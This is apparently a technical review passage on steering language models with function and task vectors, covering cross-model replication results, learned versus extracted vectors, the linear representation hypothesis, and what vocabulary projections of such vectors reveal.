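The 2023 papers covered few model families, and most of their models are now old. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These included GPT-J and early Llama models as well as Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions.

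They searched widely for a setting that works. For task vectors, the overwriting method of Hendel and colleagues, they tried every layer. For function vectors they also varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and the strength from 0.5 to 64. For a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads, that is 2,048 combinations, and they kept the best result. They also ran function vectors with settings close to the original ones, varying only the layer and trying two head counts. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given share of the model's five-example accuracy.

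| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, near-original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even after the full search, function vectors failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations. The column for full recovery needs more caution because the function-vector tests used only 50 word pairs each. At any one setting, a vector that is truly as good as five examples would fall short about half the time by chance. This problem affects the column for half recovery much less. The design otherwise favours the vectors, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best setting on the test words themselves and their recovery measure does not subtract the accuracy the model gets with no vector. Strict scoring is therefore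 unlikely to explain the failures.

These rates look much worse than the averages from 2023, partly because they are counted differently. Todd's six zero-shot scores for GPT-J are already shares of what the model can do with examples. Under the same thresholds, two of the six tasks (capitals and capitalisation) would pass 50%, and none would pass 90%. A method can average 57.5% and still fail often. The wider test also shows that the failures vary from model to model in ways nobody had predicted.

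The performance of function vectors showed almost no pattern across models, except that translation out of English was hard to induce in many of them. Task vectors were more consistent in large models and worked reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors did especially badly in Gemma 2 27B, despite its size. They worked better on average in models that had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, while task vectors usually worked the same or worse in those models.

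### Why some models resist

One explanation is that summing the outputs of a few heads works only if those heads carry most of the information about the task, which isn't always true. For capitals in GPT-J, Da Silva and colleagues got close to the best score with two of the 448 heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for the same task had no real effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English also tended to need 64 or 128 heads. Todd and colleagues settled on ten heads using GPT-J, which may be an easy case.

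Steering also depends on the choice of layer. The best layer varied widely by model and task, and in some models steering had no effect at any layer. For task vectors, accuracy was often high at the best layer but low on average across layers, so a reasonable guess at the layer can miss the effect.

Neither observation explains why models differ. Da Silva and colleagues compared the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, activation functions, context length and other features, and found no pattern that explained the failures. They also suspected that the second stage of pretraining, which many recent models go through on better text and at a lower learning rate, changes how predictions build up over the layers. But in OLMo, which has public checkpoints, logit-lens readings looked much the same at the end of each stage. This evidence comes from one model and concerns the lens more than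 function vectors. Their remaining suggestion was that the amount and quality of training data may explain the differences, but they could not test this. Finished models differ in data, architecture and training method all at once, so comparing them is unlikely to identify the cause. That would require training models that differ in only one respect.

### Is the recipe at fault, or the single vector?

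A function vector may fail because no single vector would make the model do the task, or because the extraction method did not find one that would. The search by Da Silva and colleagues shows that many failures are of the second kind, since changing the heads and the strength raised the share of combinations that passed the half mark from 47% to 76%. The results of Adler and colleagues on capitals in Gemma-2-2B also suggest this, since success depended on how they picked the ten heads.

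Yang and colleagues' learned vectors test the question more directly because they don't depend on extraction. The researchers averaged Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy over seven datasets: antonyms, capital cities, capitalisation, film reviews, question types and two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. With eight examples in the prompt, the average was just under 80%. The table compares several ways of inserting the vectors, with layer 16 of 32 as the default.

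| Insertion | Hendel's method | Todd's method | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.80% | 37.30% | 83.49% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.16% | 2.68% | 78.39% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.18% | 6.05% | 82.44% |
| Last token, layer 16, prompt with eight examples | 56.12% | 74.78% | 84.61% |

A single learned vector at a single layer did slightly better than eight examples, while both extraction methods reached less than half its score in the same model. In the bottom row, where the prompt already contained examples, the extracted vectors made the model worse, but the learned one still helped a little.

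Layer 16 is later than the point Todd and colleagues recommend, a third of the way through the model, so the 46-point gap might be smaller at a better layer. But the learned vector was also more accurate than the extracted one at every other layer, and in early layers it matched or beat the examples. Its accuracy declined with depth, though it still had a useful effect in late layers, where extracted vectors have almost none.

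The comparison is also uneven in the data each method uses. For antonyms, Yang and colleagues trained the vector on 240 word pairs and used another 160 to decide when to stop training, while the model had eight pairs in its prompt. It is not surprising that training on hundreds of answers can beat eight examples. More importantly, the test used 400 other words, so one fixed vector, added to every query, had to get the model to find antonyms the vector had not been trained on.

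The result also holds for other models and for answers longer than one word. In Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, learned vectors raised accuracy to about the same level as examples did. Another test used vectors to make the model favour immediate rewards when it answered questions such as whether to watch one movie now or two in a week. ChatGPT-5 rated the written answers, and those produced with the learned vector scored higher than those produced with examples or with either extracted vector.

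For the seven datasets, then, extracted vectors score low because of how they are extracted. This may not explain every failure that Da Silva and colleagues found, because only antonyms and capitals appear in both sets of tasks, and the seven datasets don't include translation out of English, where steering worked least well. The next experiment is to train a vector for each combination of model and task where the full search failed. If the trained vector works, the extraction method was at fault. If it also fails, despite plenty of data and a free choice of layer, that would be much stronger evidence than a failed extraction against the idea that adding one vector can induce the task.

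## What it means for a task direction to be linear and readable

Llama-3.1-8B performs seven tasks about as well with one trained vector per task as with eight examples in the prompt. These tasks are linear in the sense that adding a vector is enough to make the model perform them. Whether this means the task can also be read from that vector, or from the states it acts on, depends on what "linear" means and what one hopes to read.

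### Several claims under one name

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent concepts as directions in their activations. The concept might be the language of a text or the gender of the person it describes. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people use the name for at least three claims:

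- A concept has a direction. The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "woman" and "man".
- A linear probe can measure the concept.
- Adding a vector can change the concept while leaving other concepts alone.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, up from 16 at the end of 2023. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it. The strong version holds that models represent all their features as directions, and there are counterexamples, such as models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version holds that models represent some features this way. No experiment could refute the weak version, because it allows any number of features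 that aren't represented as directions.

Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. The result can depend on the exact choice of feature. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

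They also separate forming a representation from using it. A representation is formed if a linear map can recover the feature from the activations, and it is used if changing it changes the output in the corresponding way. A steering test with a function vector is evidence about use, but it doesn't quite meet their definition, which also requires a successful linear readout at the same layer.

### A theorem about the last layer

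Park and colleagues prove that the three claims are connected under certain conditions. They write the model's output as

$$P(y\mid x)\propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big),$$

where $\gamma(y)$ is the row of the unembedding for the word $y$ and $\lambda(x)$ is the normalised final state for the context $x$. (They call $\lambda(x)$ an embedding, but it is the vector that leaves the last layer, not the token embedding that enters the first.)

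They define a concept $W$, such as male to female, by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The concept has an *unembedding representation* $\bar\gamma_W$ if the difference within every pair is a positive multiple of this one direction. Measurement then follows in one line, because the log odds of two words are the difference of their logits:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)=\alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma_W .$$

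The positive factor $\alpha$ may differ between pairs, but the direction is the same for all of them. So $\bar\gamma_W$ works as a linear probe on the final state.

For steering they define a second direction, the *embedding representation* $\bar\lambda_W$. This is the direction in which the final state moves when the context changes from "He is the monarch of England," to "She is the monarch of England," and nothing else about the next word changes. Park and colleagues prove that

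$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W>0,\qquad \bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z=0$$

for every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of $W$, such as English to French. Adding $\bar\lambda_W$ to the final state therefore makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" against "king" where they were.

The direction that measures a feature is generally different from the direction that steers it. Suppose each state consists of two numbers, and the probe directions are $(1,0)$ for gender and $(1,1)$ for French. Adding the gender probe direction $(1,0)$ to a state raises both the gender and French scores by 1. Adding $(1,-1)$ also raises the gender score by 1 but leaves the French score unchanged, so $(1,-1)$ is the direction that steers gender.

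Park and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. They define a causal inner product, which is a way of measuring angles that makes independent concepts perpendicular, and prove that it turns a concept's measuring direction into its steering direction. Under the further assumption that one concept's value in a random vocabulary word carries no information about an independent concept, they can estimate such a product from the unembedding alone:

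$$\langle\bar\gamma,\bar\gamma'\rangle_C=\bar\gamma^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma',\qquad \bar\lambda_W=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_W,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding's rows over the vocabulary. This is one choice out of a family that the theory allows.

Training does not single out the ordinary dot product, so it is not a suitable way to compare steering vectors with probes. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain that a steering vector is a displacement, while a probe is a rule for turning a state into a number, so a change of coordinates affects them differently. Suppose a state's first coordinate is expressed in units a hundred times smaller, such as centimetres instead of metres. A displacement of $(1,1)$ becomes $(100,1)$, but a probe with weights $(1,1)$ needs weights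 $(0.01,1)$ to give the same readings. The two lists of numbers were identical and are now almost perpendicular, though the model has not changed. Yao and colleagues prove that, without an inner product, the only rule for converting probes into steering vectors that stays consistent under every such change of coordinates is the one that turns every probe into zero. Researchers often add a probe's weights to a state anyway, because both have the same number of entries.

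### How far the theorem reaches

Park and colleagues tested their account on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including country to capital and several pairs of languages. For every concept except "thing to part", the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. They also steered the model by adding the male-to-female vector to its final state. After "Long live the", adding more of the vector made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

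Their finding that independent concepts are nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives evidence that directions are nearly perpendicular practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't be. In thousands of dimensions, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular. This objection does not affect the steering results.

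Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) also give a theoretical reason to expect such directions in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, which studies a simplified model of next-word prediction. If the model has learned the right odds for a concept, and those odds don't depend on the other concepts, then the word pairs for that concept must differ along parallel directions, at least in the part of the space that the odds constrain. They also prove that gradient descent, on a simplified piece of the training problem, aligns the differences without that condition.

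All these theorems concern the final state. Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues warn against citing the results for those layers. In experiments, linear probes and steering usually work best in a model's middle layers, where the theorems don't apply, and nobody has explained why.

The reliance on word pairs is a further limit. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, observe that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Truthfulness has no word pair, since no single word makes "The earth is flat" false. Nguyen and Leng build directions from differences between activations instead. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*,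 extend the theory to categories such as "is an animal". This extension would also suit an output class such as capitals.

The original definition fits some tasks but not others. Park and colleagues assume that the output word reveals the value of the concept, as "queen" reveals female. "Paris" likewise reveals that the task was to name a capital rather than a language, and the step from "French" to "Paris" could well be parallel to the step from "Japanese" to "Tokyo". But "cold" does not reveal the task, because it could be the antonym of "hot" or a synonym of "chilly". The steps from synonym to antonym are also unlikely to be parallel, because the step from "warm" to "cold" for the query "hot" goes down in temperature, while the step from "chilly" to "hot" for the query "cold" goes up. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a readable direction for antonyms, even at the last layer.

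### What an added vector does to the logits

A short calculation shows why the layer matters so much. If $v$ is added at the very end, and normalisation is left aside, the logits become

$$W_U(h_L+v)=W_Uh_L+W_Uv .$$

The shift $W_Uv$ is the same for every input. It can raise the logits of all capitals at once, and the right capital may then have the highest logit if it already ranked above the other capitals. But the shift cannot produce that ranking for each query, because it changes the log odds of "Paris" against "Tokyo" by the same amount whether the query is France or Japan.

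For antonyms this rules out steering at the last layer altogether, at least for a model that would otherwise repeat its query. Say the logit of "cold" minus the logit of "hot" is $-2$ after the query "hot" and $+2$ after the query "cold". The vector adds the same number $u$ to both differences. To get the two antonyms, we would need

$$-2+u>0\quad\text{and}\quad 2+u<0,$$

which no number satisfies. A normalisation that only rescales the state doesn't help, because dividing by a positive number leaves both signs as they are.

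At an earlier layer $\ell$, the vector also affects what the later layers compute. To first order, the change in the final state is $Jv$, where the Jacobian $J=\partial h_L/\partial h_\ell$ is the matrix that describes how a small change in the earlier state changes the final one. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, $J$ is the identity matrix $I$ plus a matrix $K$ for the response of the later heads and MLPs. The logits then shift by about

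$$W_UJv=W_Uv+W_UKv .$$

The first term is the part of the vector that stays in the sum, and the second is the change in what later components add. These components are nonlinear, so $K$ depends on the state, and the same $v$ can raise "cold" after "hot" and "hot" after "cold". (For a vector as long as a function vector, how good this approximation is remains a separate, empirical question.)

Vocabulary projection applies the unembedding directly to $v$, which gives only $W_Uv$. In the terms of Petrowitsch and colleagues, the logit lens is the special case $J=I$. If a function vector works mainly through the later layers, its projection omits most of its effect.

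### A toy model of a task switch

A very small model shows how far steering and reading can come apart. Its residual stream has six numbers. One is the country $c$, which is $+1$ for France and $-1$ for Japan. Another is the task $t$, which is 0 for "name the language" and 1 for "name the capital". The remaining four are slots for the words "Paris", "Tokyo", "French" and "Japanese". They start at zero, and the unembedding reads only them. A single MLP fills the slots, using the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

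$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Paris}&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c+t-1), & \text{Tokyo}&=\mathrm{ReLU}(-c+t-1),\\
\text{French}&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-t), & \text{Japanese}&=\mathrm{ReLU}(-c-t).
\end{aligned}$$

| Country | $t$ | Paris | Tokyo | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let $v$ be one unit of $t$. Adding $v$ before the MLP switches the model from naming languages to naming the correct capitals. The vocabulary projection of $v$ is zero for all four words because the unembedding doesn't read $t$, and the logit lens on the steered state before the MLP also gives zero for all four. All three claims of the linear representation hypothesis still hold at this layer: the task has a direction, a linear probe on $t$ measures the task perfectly, and adding $v$ changes the task without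 changing the country.

A trained probe could also find the answer before the model computes it. The inputs to the ReLUs are a linear function of $c$ and $t$, and the largest input always corresponds to the right word. So a probe that predicts the answer at this layer would show that the necessary information is present, but not that the model has combined it yet.

Steering after the MLP works much less well. A vector that raises both capitals by 1 and lowers both languages by 1 gives France a score of 1 for "Paris" and 1 for "Tokyo". The MLP had set both capitals to zero, so the word slots don't distinguish them. Without the MLP's ReLU, "Paris" would have started 2 points ahead of "Tokyo", and the same fixed shift would have been enough.

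The Jacobian recovers what the projection misses. At $t=0.5$, halfway through the switch, the effect of $v$ on the logits of Paris, Tokyo, French and Japanese is

$$\text{France: }(1,0,-1,0),\qquad \text{Japan: }(0,1,0,-1),\qquad \text{average: }\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\big).$$

The Jacobian for one country points to the right answer. Averaged over both countries, it favours the two capitals equally, and these make up the output class. The result also depends on where we compute the Jacobian. At $t=-0.5$ the capital units are off for both countries, and the average effect is $(0,0,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which would suggest that the vector suppresses languages and has nothing to do with capitals.

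*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, which replaces the later layers with their Jacobian averaged over a thousand prompts and many token positions. The lens often gives meaningful words at depths where the logit lens doesn't. But in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) stress that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. They show that the lens favours directions whose effect is similar across contexts, and measure this similarity by dividing the length of the average effect by the average length of the effects.

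For the toy model's logits, this ratio is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. With $N$ countries, each with its own capital and language, it falls to $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.1 for a hundred countries, and the average raises each capital's logit by only $1/N$. Averaging therefore tends to hide a direction that gives a different right answer for every input. It may hide less in real models, because the unembedding rows for capitals probably share a component that would survive the average.

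The toy model keeps country and task in separate coordinates, and there is some evidence that real models do something similar. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic researchers swapped the Jacobian-lens direction for one country with that for another, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for the capital, the language or the continent. They did the same for months, animals and number words. The right answer for the new item ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. So at least some of the time, a model stores a country in a form that it can use for several tasks. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens.

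### Four things one might read

People can mean quite different things when they ask whether a function vector is "readable". The table uses a vector for capitals and the query "Japan".

| What one might read | What it would look like | Depends on the query? |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | "Tokyo" at the top | Yes |
| The output class | Many capitals near the top | No |
| The name of the task | "capital" near the top | No |
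| The presence of the vector | A probe detects that someone added it | No |

A function vector is the same for every query, so projecting it through the unembedding cannot give the right answer for each one. Only a state from a particular run can do that. If projecting the capitals vector doesn't rank "Tokyo" first, that is not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

A projection would most naturally show the task's output class. A list of capitals reveals a lot about the task, but a list of common adjectives would fit antonyms, synonyms and several other tasks. For antonyms, the name of the task would be much more informative, but there is no obvious reason for a model to store it as a direction that raises the logit of "antonym". If that direction were strong at the last layer, the model would output "antonym" instead of an actual antonym such as "cold".

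Presence is the easiest thing to detect and the least informative. A derivation by Lee and colleagues shows why. Take the dot product of the steered state with $v$ itself:

$$(h+\alpha v)\cdot v=h\cdot v+\alpha\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

If $v$ is long enough, the added term is larger than the ordinary variation in $h\cdot v$, and a simple threshold detects the vector every time. This works as well for a random vector that has no useful effect on the model. So the task may not be readable even if a probe can tell steered states from unsteered ones.

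### From steering to reading, premise by premise

The expectation that a steerable task should be readable rests on an argument like this:

1. Adding $v$ at some layer makes the model do the task.
2. The model itself represents the task along $v$ at that layer.
3. The direction that switches the task on is also the direction that shows whether it is on.
4. A direction keeps its meaning from that layer to the last one.
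5. The vocabulary has words for the task or its answers, and the direction points towards them.
6. Therefore the unembedding will show the task or its answers, in the vector or in the states.

Reading the task from an ordinary run requires the model to use $v$ on ordinary prompts, although projecting $v$ itself through the unembedding does not. Steering results are weaker evidence of that use than they seem. A trained vector may steer the model through a mechanism that examples in a prompt never activate, and in the tests by Pham and colleagues and by Adler and colleagues, vectors built from largely different heads could steer the same task.

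The premise that directions keep their meaning is exactly true only at the last layer. Yao and colleagues object to carrying a direction from one layer to another merely because the layers' vectors have the same length. The objection is weaker within one residual stream, because the layers all add to the same vector and any change of coordinates must apply to all of them at once. But sharing coordinates does not guarantee that a direction means the same thing at every layer. In the toy model, $t$ stays in the stream to the end, and the unembedding never reads it.

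In the Anthropic paper, researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the Jacobian-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so it was evidently still using information about the language that the swap hadn't changed. The test covered only eight passages, and naming a capital may be more like naming an author than like continuing a text. Still, a model can do something reliably without relying on the direction for the word that describes it.

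### Do detecting and steering directions coincide?

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, directly tested the premise about detecting and steering, though on single concepts rather than tasks. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite a model's state as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction belongs to a feature that is active only on some inputs. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, then add its direction to the model's state to steer the model towards that label.

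Arad and colleagues listed the top 20 tokens in the vocabulary projection of each feature's direction and computed two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that also appear on this list. The output score measures how much the model's probability for the best-ranked token on the list rises when they strongly amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

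In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third this was reversed, and in between both scores were low.

One feature in layer 8 of the smaller model responds to the word "primary", and its projection lists variants of that word. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", with only an occasional "primary", as if the previous word had been "primary". The later layers had largely turned a direction for the current word into a prediction of the next one. In the notation above, $W_Uv$ gives "primary" and $W_UJv$ gives something closer to "school". By contrast, the projection of a feature in layer 22 lists forms of "hair", though the inputs that activate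 it don't contain those words, and moderate steering gives a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

Selecting features by output score improved steering. Without selection, the generated texts contained on average about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list. With only the features that scored at least 0.9, they contained 1.1 to 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no real difference. Counting these tokens is a partly circular way to measure steering, because the output score uses the same tokens.

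A test on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the steered text, avoids that problem. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over the published score for SAEs, but part of the gain did not come from selection. In layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the published score was 0.191, their rerun without selection scored 0.293, and selection raised this to 0.546. In layer 31, the corresponding scores were 0.140, 0.387 and 0.470. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

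Later work makes the practical benefit less certain. *From Input to Output* (2026) compares selection methods on 500 pairs of concepts and features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. A method that uses evidence about both inputs and outputs did 30.5% better than selection by output score, averaged over how many features each method kept, and 23.2% better than no selection, which implies that selection by output score did about 6% worse than no selection. AxBench uses one steering strength for all SAE features, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) tunes it for each feature and finds that SAEs can then beat simple baselines, so some features that seem unable to steer may only need a different strength.

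The contrast between layers doesn't depend on how useful the selection is, and it is evidence against assuming that a direction that detects a concept will also steer towards it. The contrast is less informative about the converse, which matters more for function vectors, because the output score counts a direction as steering only if it raises the tokens in its own projection. A direction like $t$ in the toy model has a blank projection, so it would probably score near zero however well it switched the task. Finding such directions in a real model requires measuring steering by task accuracy and examining the projection separately.

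## What a function vector shows when projected onto the vocabulary

Projecting a function vector through the unembedding gives a ranked list of tokens, and the published lists differ widely. Todd and colleagues mostly found possible answers to the task, such as the names of capitals. Hendel and colleagues also found words that describe the task, including "capital" and "alphabet". Nadaf found little except word fragments, even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy.

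### Answers, task names and fragments

The lists vary a lot even within one model. These are the top five tokens for Todd's six main tasks in GPT-J:

| Task | Top tokens |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Present to past | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Capitalisation | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
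| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| English to French | masc, embr, è and two garbled symbols |

A fixed vector can't encode the right answer for every query, so about the most its projection can show is a sample of the output class. The vectors for capital cities, plurals and past tenses produce such samples, and the capitalisation list consists of capitalised words. The antonym list is odd because it includes "negate" and "counterpart", which are closer to descriptions of the task than to answers. The vectors for translation into German and Spanish produce much the same fragments as the French one.

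A vector can project to words that fit its task and still do little to steer the model. The vector for naming an athlete's sport projects to "basketball", "football", "soccer", "baseball" and "tennis", and the one for judging sentiment projects to "positive", "negative" and "neutral", but adding either vector to GPT-J had little effect on its task. The French vector, which projects to nonsense, reached 44.7% accuracy.

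Hendel and colleagues projected the whole state that they move from one prompt to another. They used the same recipe on three models, and the top five tokens were:

| Task | LLaMA 13B | GPT-J | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Paris, its, capital, central, Conc | London, Paris, New, West, Berlin | the, in, a, C, N |
| Verb to "-ing" form | cin, thats, gram, Lorenzo, cian | getting, storing, working, moving, playing | in, t, m, r, a |
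| French to English | Mason, gram, immer, Santi, latin | other, name, the, true, is | in, and, m, d, a |
| Previous letter | e, y, unknown, alphabet, preceding | b, c, v, g, s | r, b, a, d, m |

In LLaMA 13B, "English" is ninth of the twenty tokens listed for French to English, and "translate" is sixteenth. "Partici", presumably the start of "participle", is ninth for the "-ing" forms. For the task about the previous letter, "alphabet" and "preceding" are fourth and fifth, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence, though an occasional match among twenty tokens could be. None of the words that describe a task appeared in the prompts. The lists also contain many irrelevant tokens.

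The more readable vectors don't steer best. LLaMA 13B got 34% of the answers right with the previous-letter vector and 50% with examples. Pythia 12B scored 86% on "-ing" forms with a vector that projects mainly to function words and single letters. It also translated French better than LLaMA 13B (68% against 54%).

Nadaf automatically scored each list by the share of the vector's top 50 tokens that match any correct answer in the task's data. The average score for each model ranged from 0.003 to 0.035, so even the best model averaged fewer than two matching tokens in 50. Vectors for past tenses, plurals and English-to-Spanish translation passed 90% steering accuracy in some models but still projected to fragments such as "deo" and "oman". The exception was the task of naming a word's first letter. In the base Llama-3.1-8B model, about 82% of the top tokens for that vector were single characters.

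### Rebuilding a vector from its words

Todd and colleagues tested whether the projected words are what makes a function vector work. They built a new vector that projects to the same words and tried to steer with it. Write $D(v)$ for the distribution over tokens that the logit-lens formula gives for a vector $v$. They take $D(v_t)$ for the original vector, keep only its $k$ most probable tokens and call the resulting distribution $Q_{t,k}$. Then they search for a vector whose projection matches this target as closely as possible:

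$$\hat v_{t,k}=\arg\min_v\Big(-\sum_i Q_{t,k}(i)\,\log D(v)_i\Big).$$

Finally, they used $\hat v_{t,k}$ as the function vector on zero-shot prompts, both with the top 100 tokens and with all of the roughly 50,000. The match was always close, with a KL divergence (a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions) of at most 0.015.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
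|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

With 100 tokens, four of the six rebuilt vectors score between 4.4% and 5.7%, about the same as GPT-J's average of 5.5% on these tasks with no vector. The rebuilt vector for plurals keeps about half of the original vector's accuracy, and the one for capitals keeps about 70%. This is consistent with the rebuilt vectors only promoting a class of words, which can be enough for capitals but not for antonyms.

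The last column is harder to interpret than it looks. GPT-J's unembedding maps 4,096 numbers to about 50,000 scores, so two different normalised vectors should almost never give the same distribution. If the new vector matched the original's distribution exactly over all tokens, the two vectors would therefore be equal except for their length and a constant added to every entry, which the normalisation removes. The constant would not affect the later layers, because they normalise their inputs too. The length does affect the result of adding the vector to a state, but the formula does not determine the length.

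So the accuracy that the rebuilt vectors lose must come from a wrong length or from the small mismatch that remains. Two vectors can differ greatly and still have a small mismatch, because KL divergence weights each token by its probability under the original vector. Tokens that the original vector makes very unlikely hardly count, so the new vector is almost free to differ in directions that affect only those tokens. Capitals had the closest match of all six tasks, with a KL divergence of 0.0019, but still lost 54 points of accuracy.

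It is also strange that capitals do better with 100 tokens than with all of them. The results varied a lot between random seeds (standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 points), but the 29-point gap is probably not just noise. It may arise because the 100-token target gives no probability to other tokens, which could make the rebuilt vector push harder towards capitals than the original does.

Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector contains something its top decoded words don't express, and the 100-token results support this well. They also argue that function vectors can't be reduced to a probability distribution over words, but this test doesn't establish that, and the French vector is evidence against it. Its top tokens are nonsense, yet a vector rebuilt from the full distribution scores 42.0%, compared with 44.7% for the original. The information about French therefore seems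 to be in the projection, spread over thousands of small score differences that nobody could read from a list of tokens.

The top tokens are also a poor guide to what the vector does to the output. Todd and colleagues measured how much each token's log probability rose when they added the vector. For the query "South Africa", the capitals vector raised "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7 and "Johannes" by 4.2. "London", "Moscow" and "Paris", all in the vector's top five, rose by only 1.0 to 1.3. In natural logarithms, this means that the vector multiplied the probability of "Pret" by about 30 times as much as that of "London". For "static", the antonym vector raised "evolving" by 4.0 and "dynamic" by 3.7, while "counterpart" gained 0.4 and "lesser" lost 0.3. In each of these few chosen examples, the tokens that gained most are plausible answers to the specific query.

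### Why the lists disagree

Nadaf presents the incoherent projections as a replication of Todd's result. Both studies agree that a vector's top tokens don't explain its effect, but most of Todd's token lists are coherent. Several differences between the studies could account for this discrepancy.

One suspect is the final normalisation, which the model learned to apply to whole states and not to differences between them. It turns out to be mostly harmless. The Llama, Gemma and Mistral models that Nadaf tested all use a normalisation of the form

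$$\mathrm{norm}(v)=g\odot\frac{v}{\mathrm{rms}(v)},$$

where $\mathrm{rms}(v)$ is the root mean square of the entries and $g$ is a fixed list of factors, one for each entry. Multiplying $v$ by any positive number changes nothing. This is reassuring, because Nadaf's vectors have an average length of about 280 in Gemma and about 10 in Mistral. The factors in $g$ do change the direction, but they do the same to every ordinary state. GPT-J's normalisation also subtracts the mean and adds a fixed vector, which could distort the projection of something that isn't a whole state. But GPT-J is the model with the most readable lists.

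The result clearly depends on the model. Hendel's method, applied unchanged to three models, gave task names in one, answers in another and mostly function words in the third. In GPT-J, both Hendel's whole states and Todd's sums of head outputs give city names, so here the model seems to matter more than the method. These results can't settle the disagreement with Nadaf, whose models are all newer than those in the 2023 papers.

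Part of the gap comes from what counts as a relevant token. Nadaf's score accepts only answers that occur in the task's own data, which has 90 word pairs for plurals. "Helmets" and "phones" would count only if they were among those 90 answers, and "capital" and "opposite" would not count on their tasks. The 82% for first letters must rest on a looser count, because it would bring that model's average to 0.068 even if the other eleven tasks scored zero, and that is about twice the highest average in the study. But a stricter score can't explain why one projection gives plurals and another gives "deo" and "oman". Almost any list of 90 capitals would also include most of the five cities in Todd's projection, so those would count under the stricter score too.

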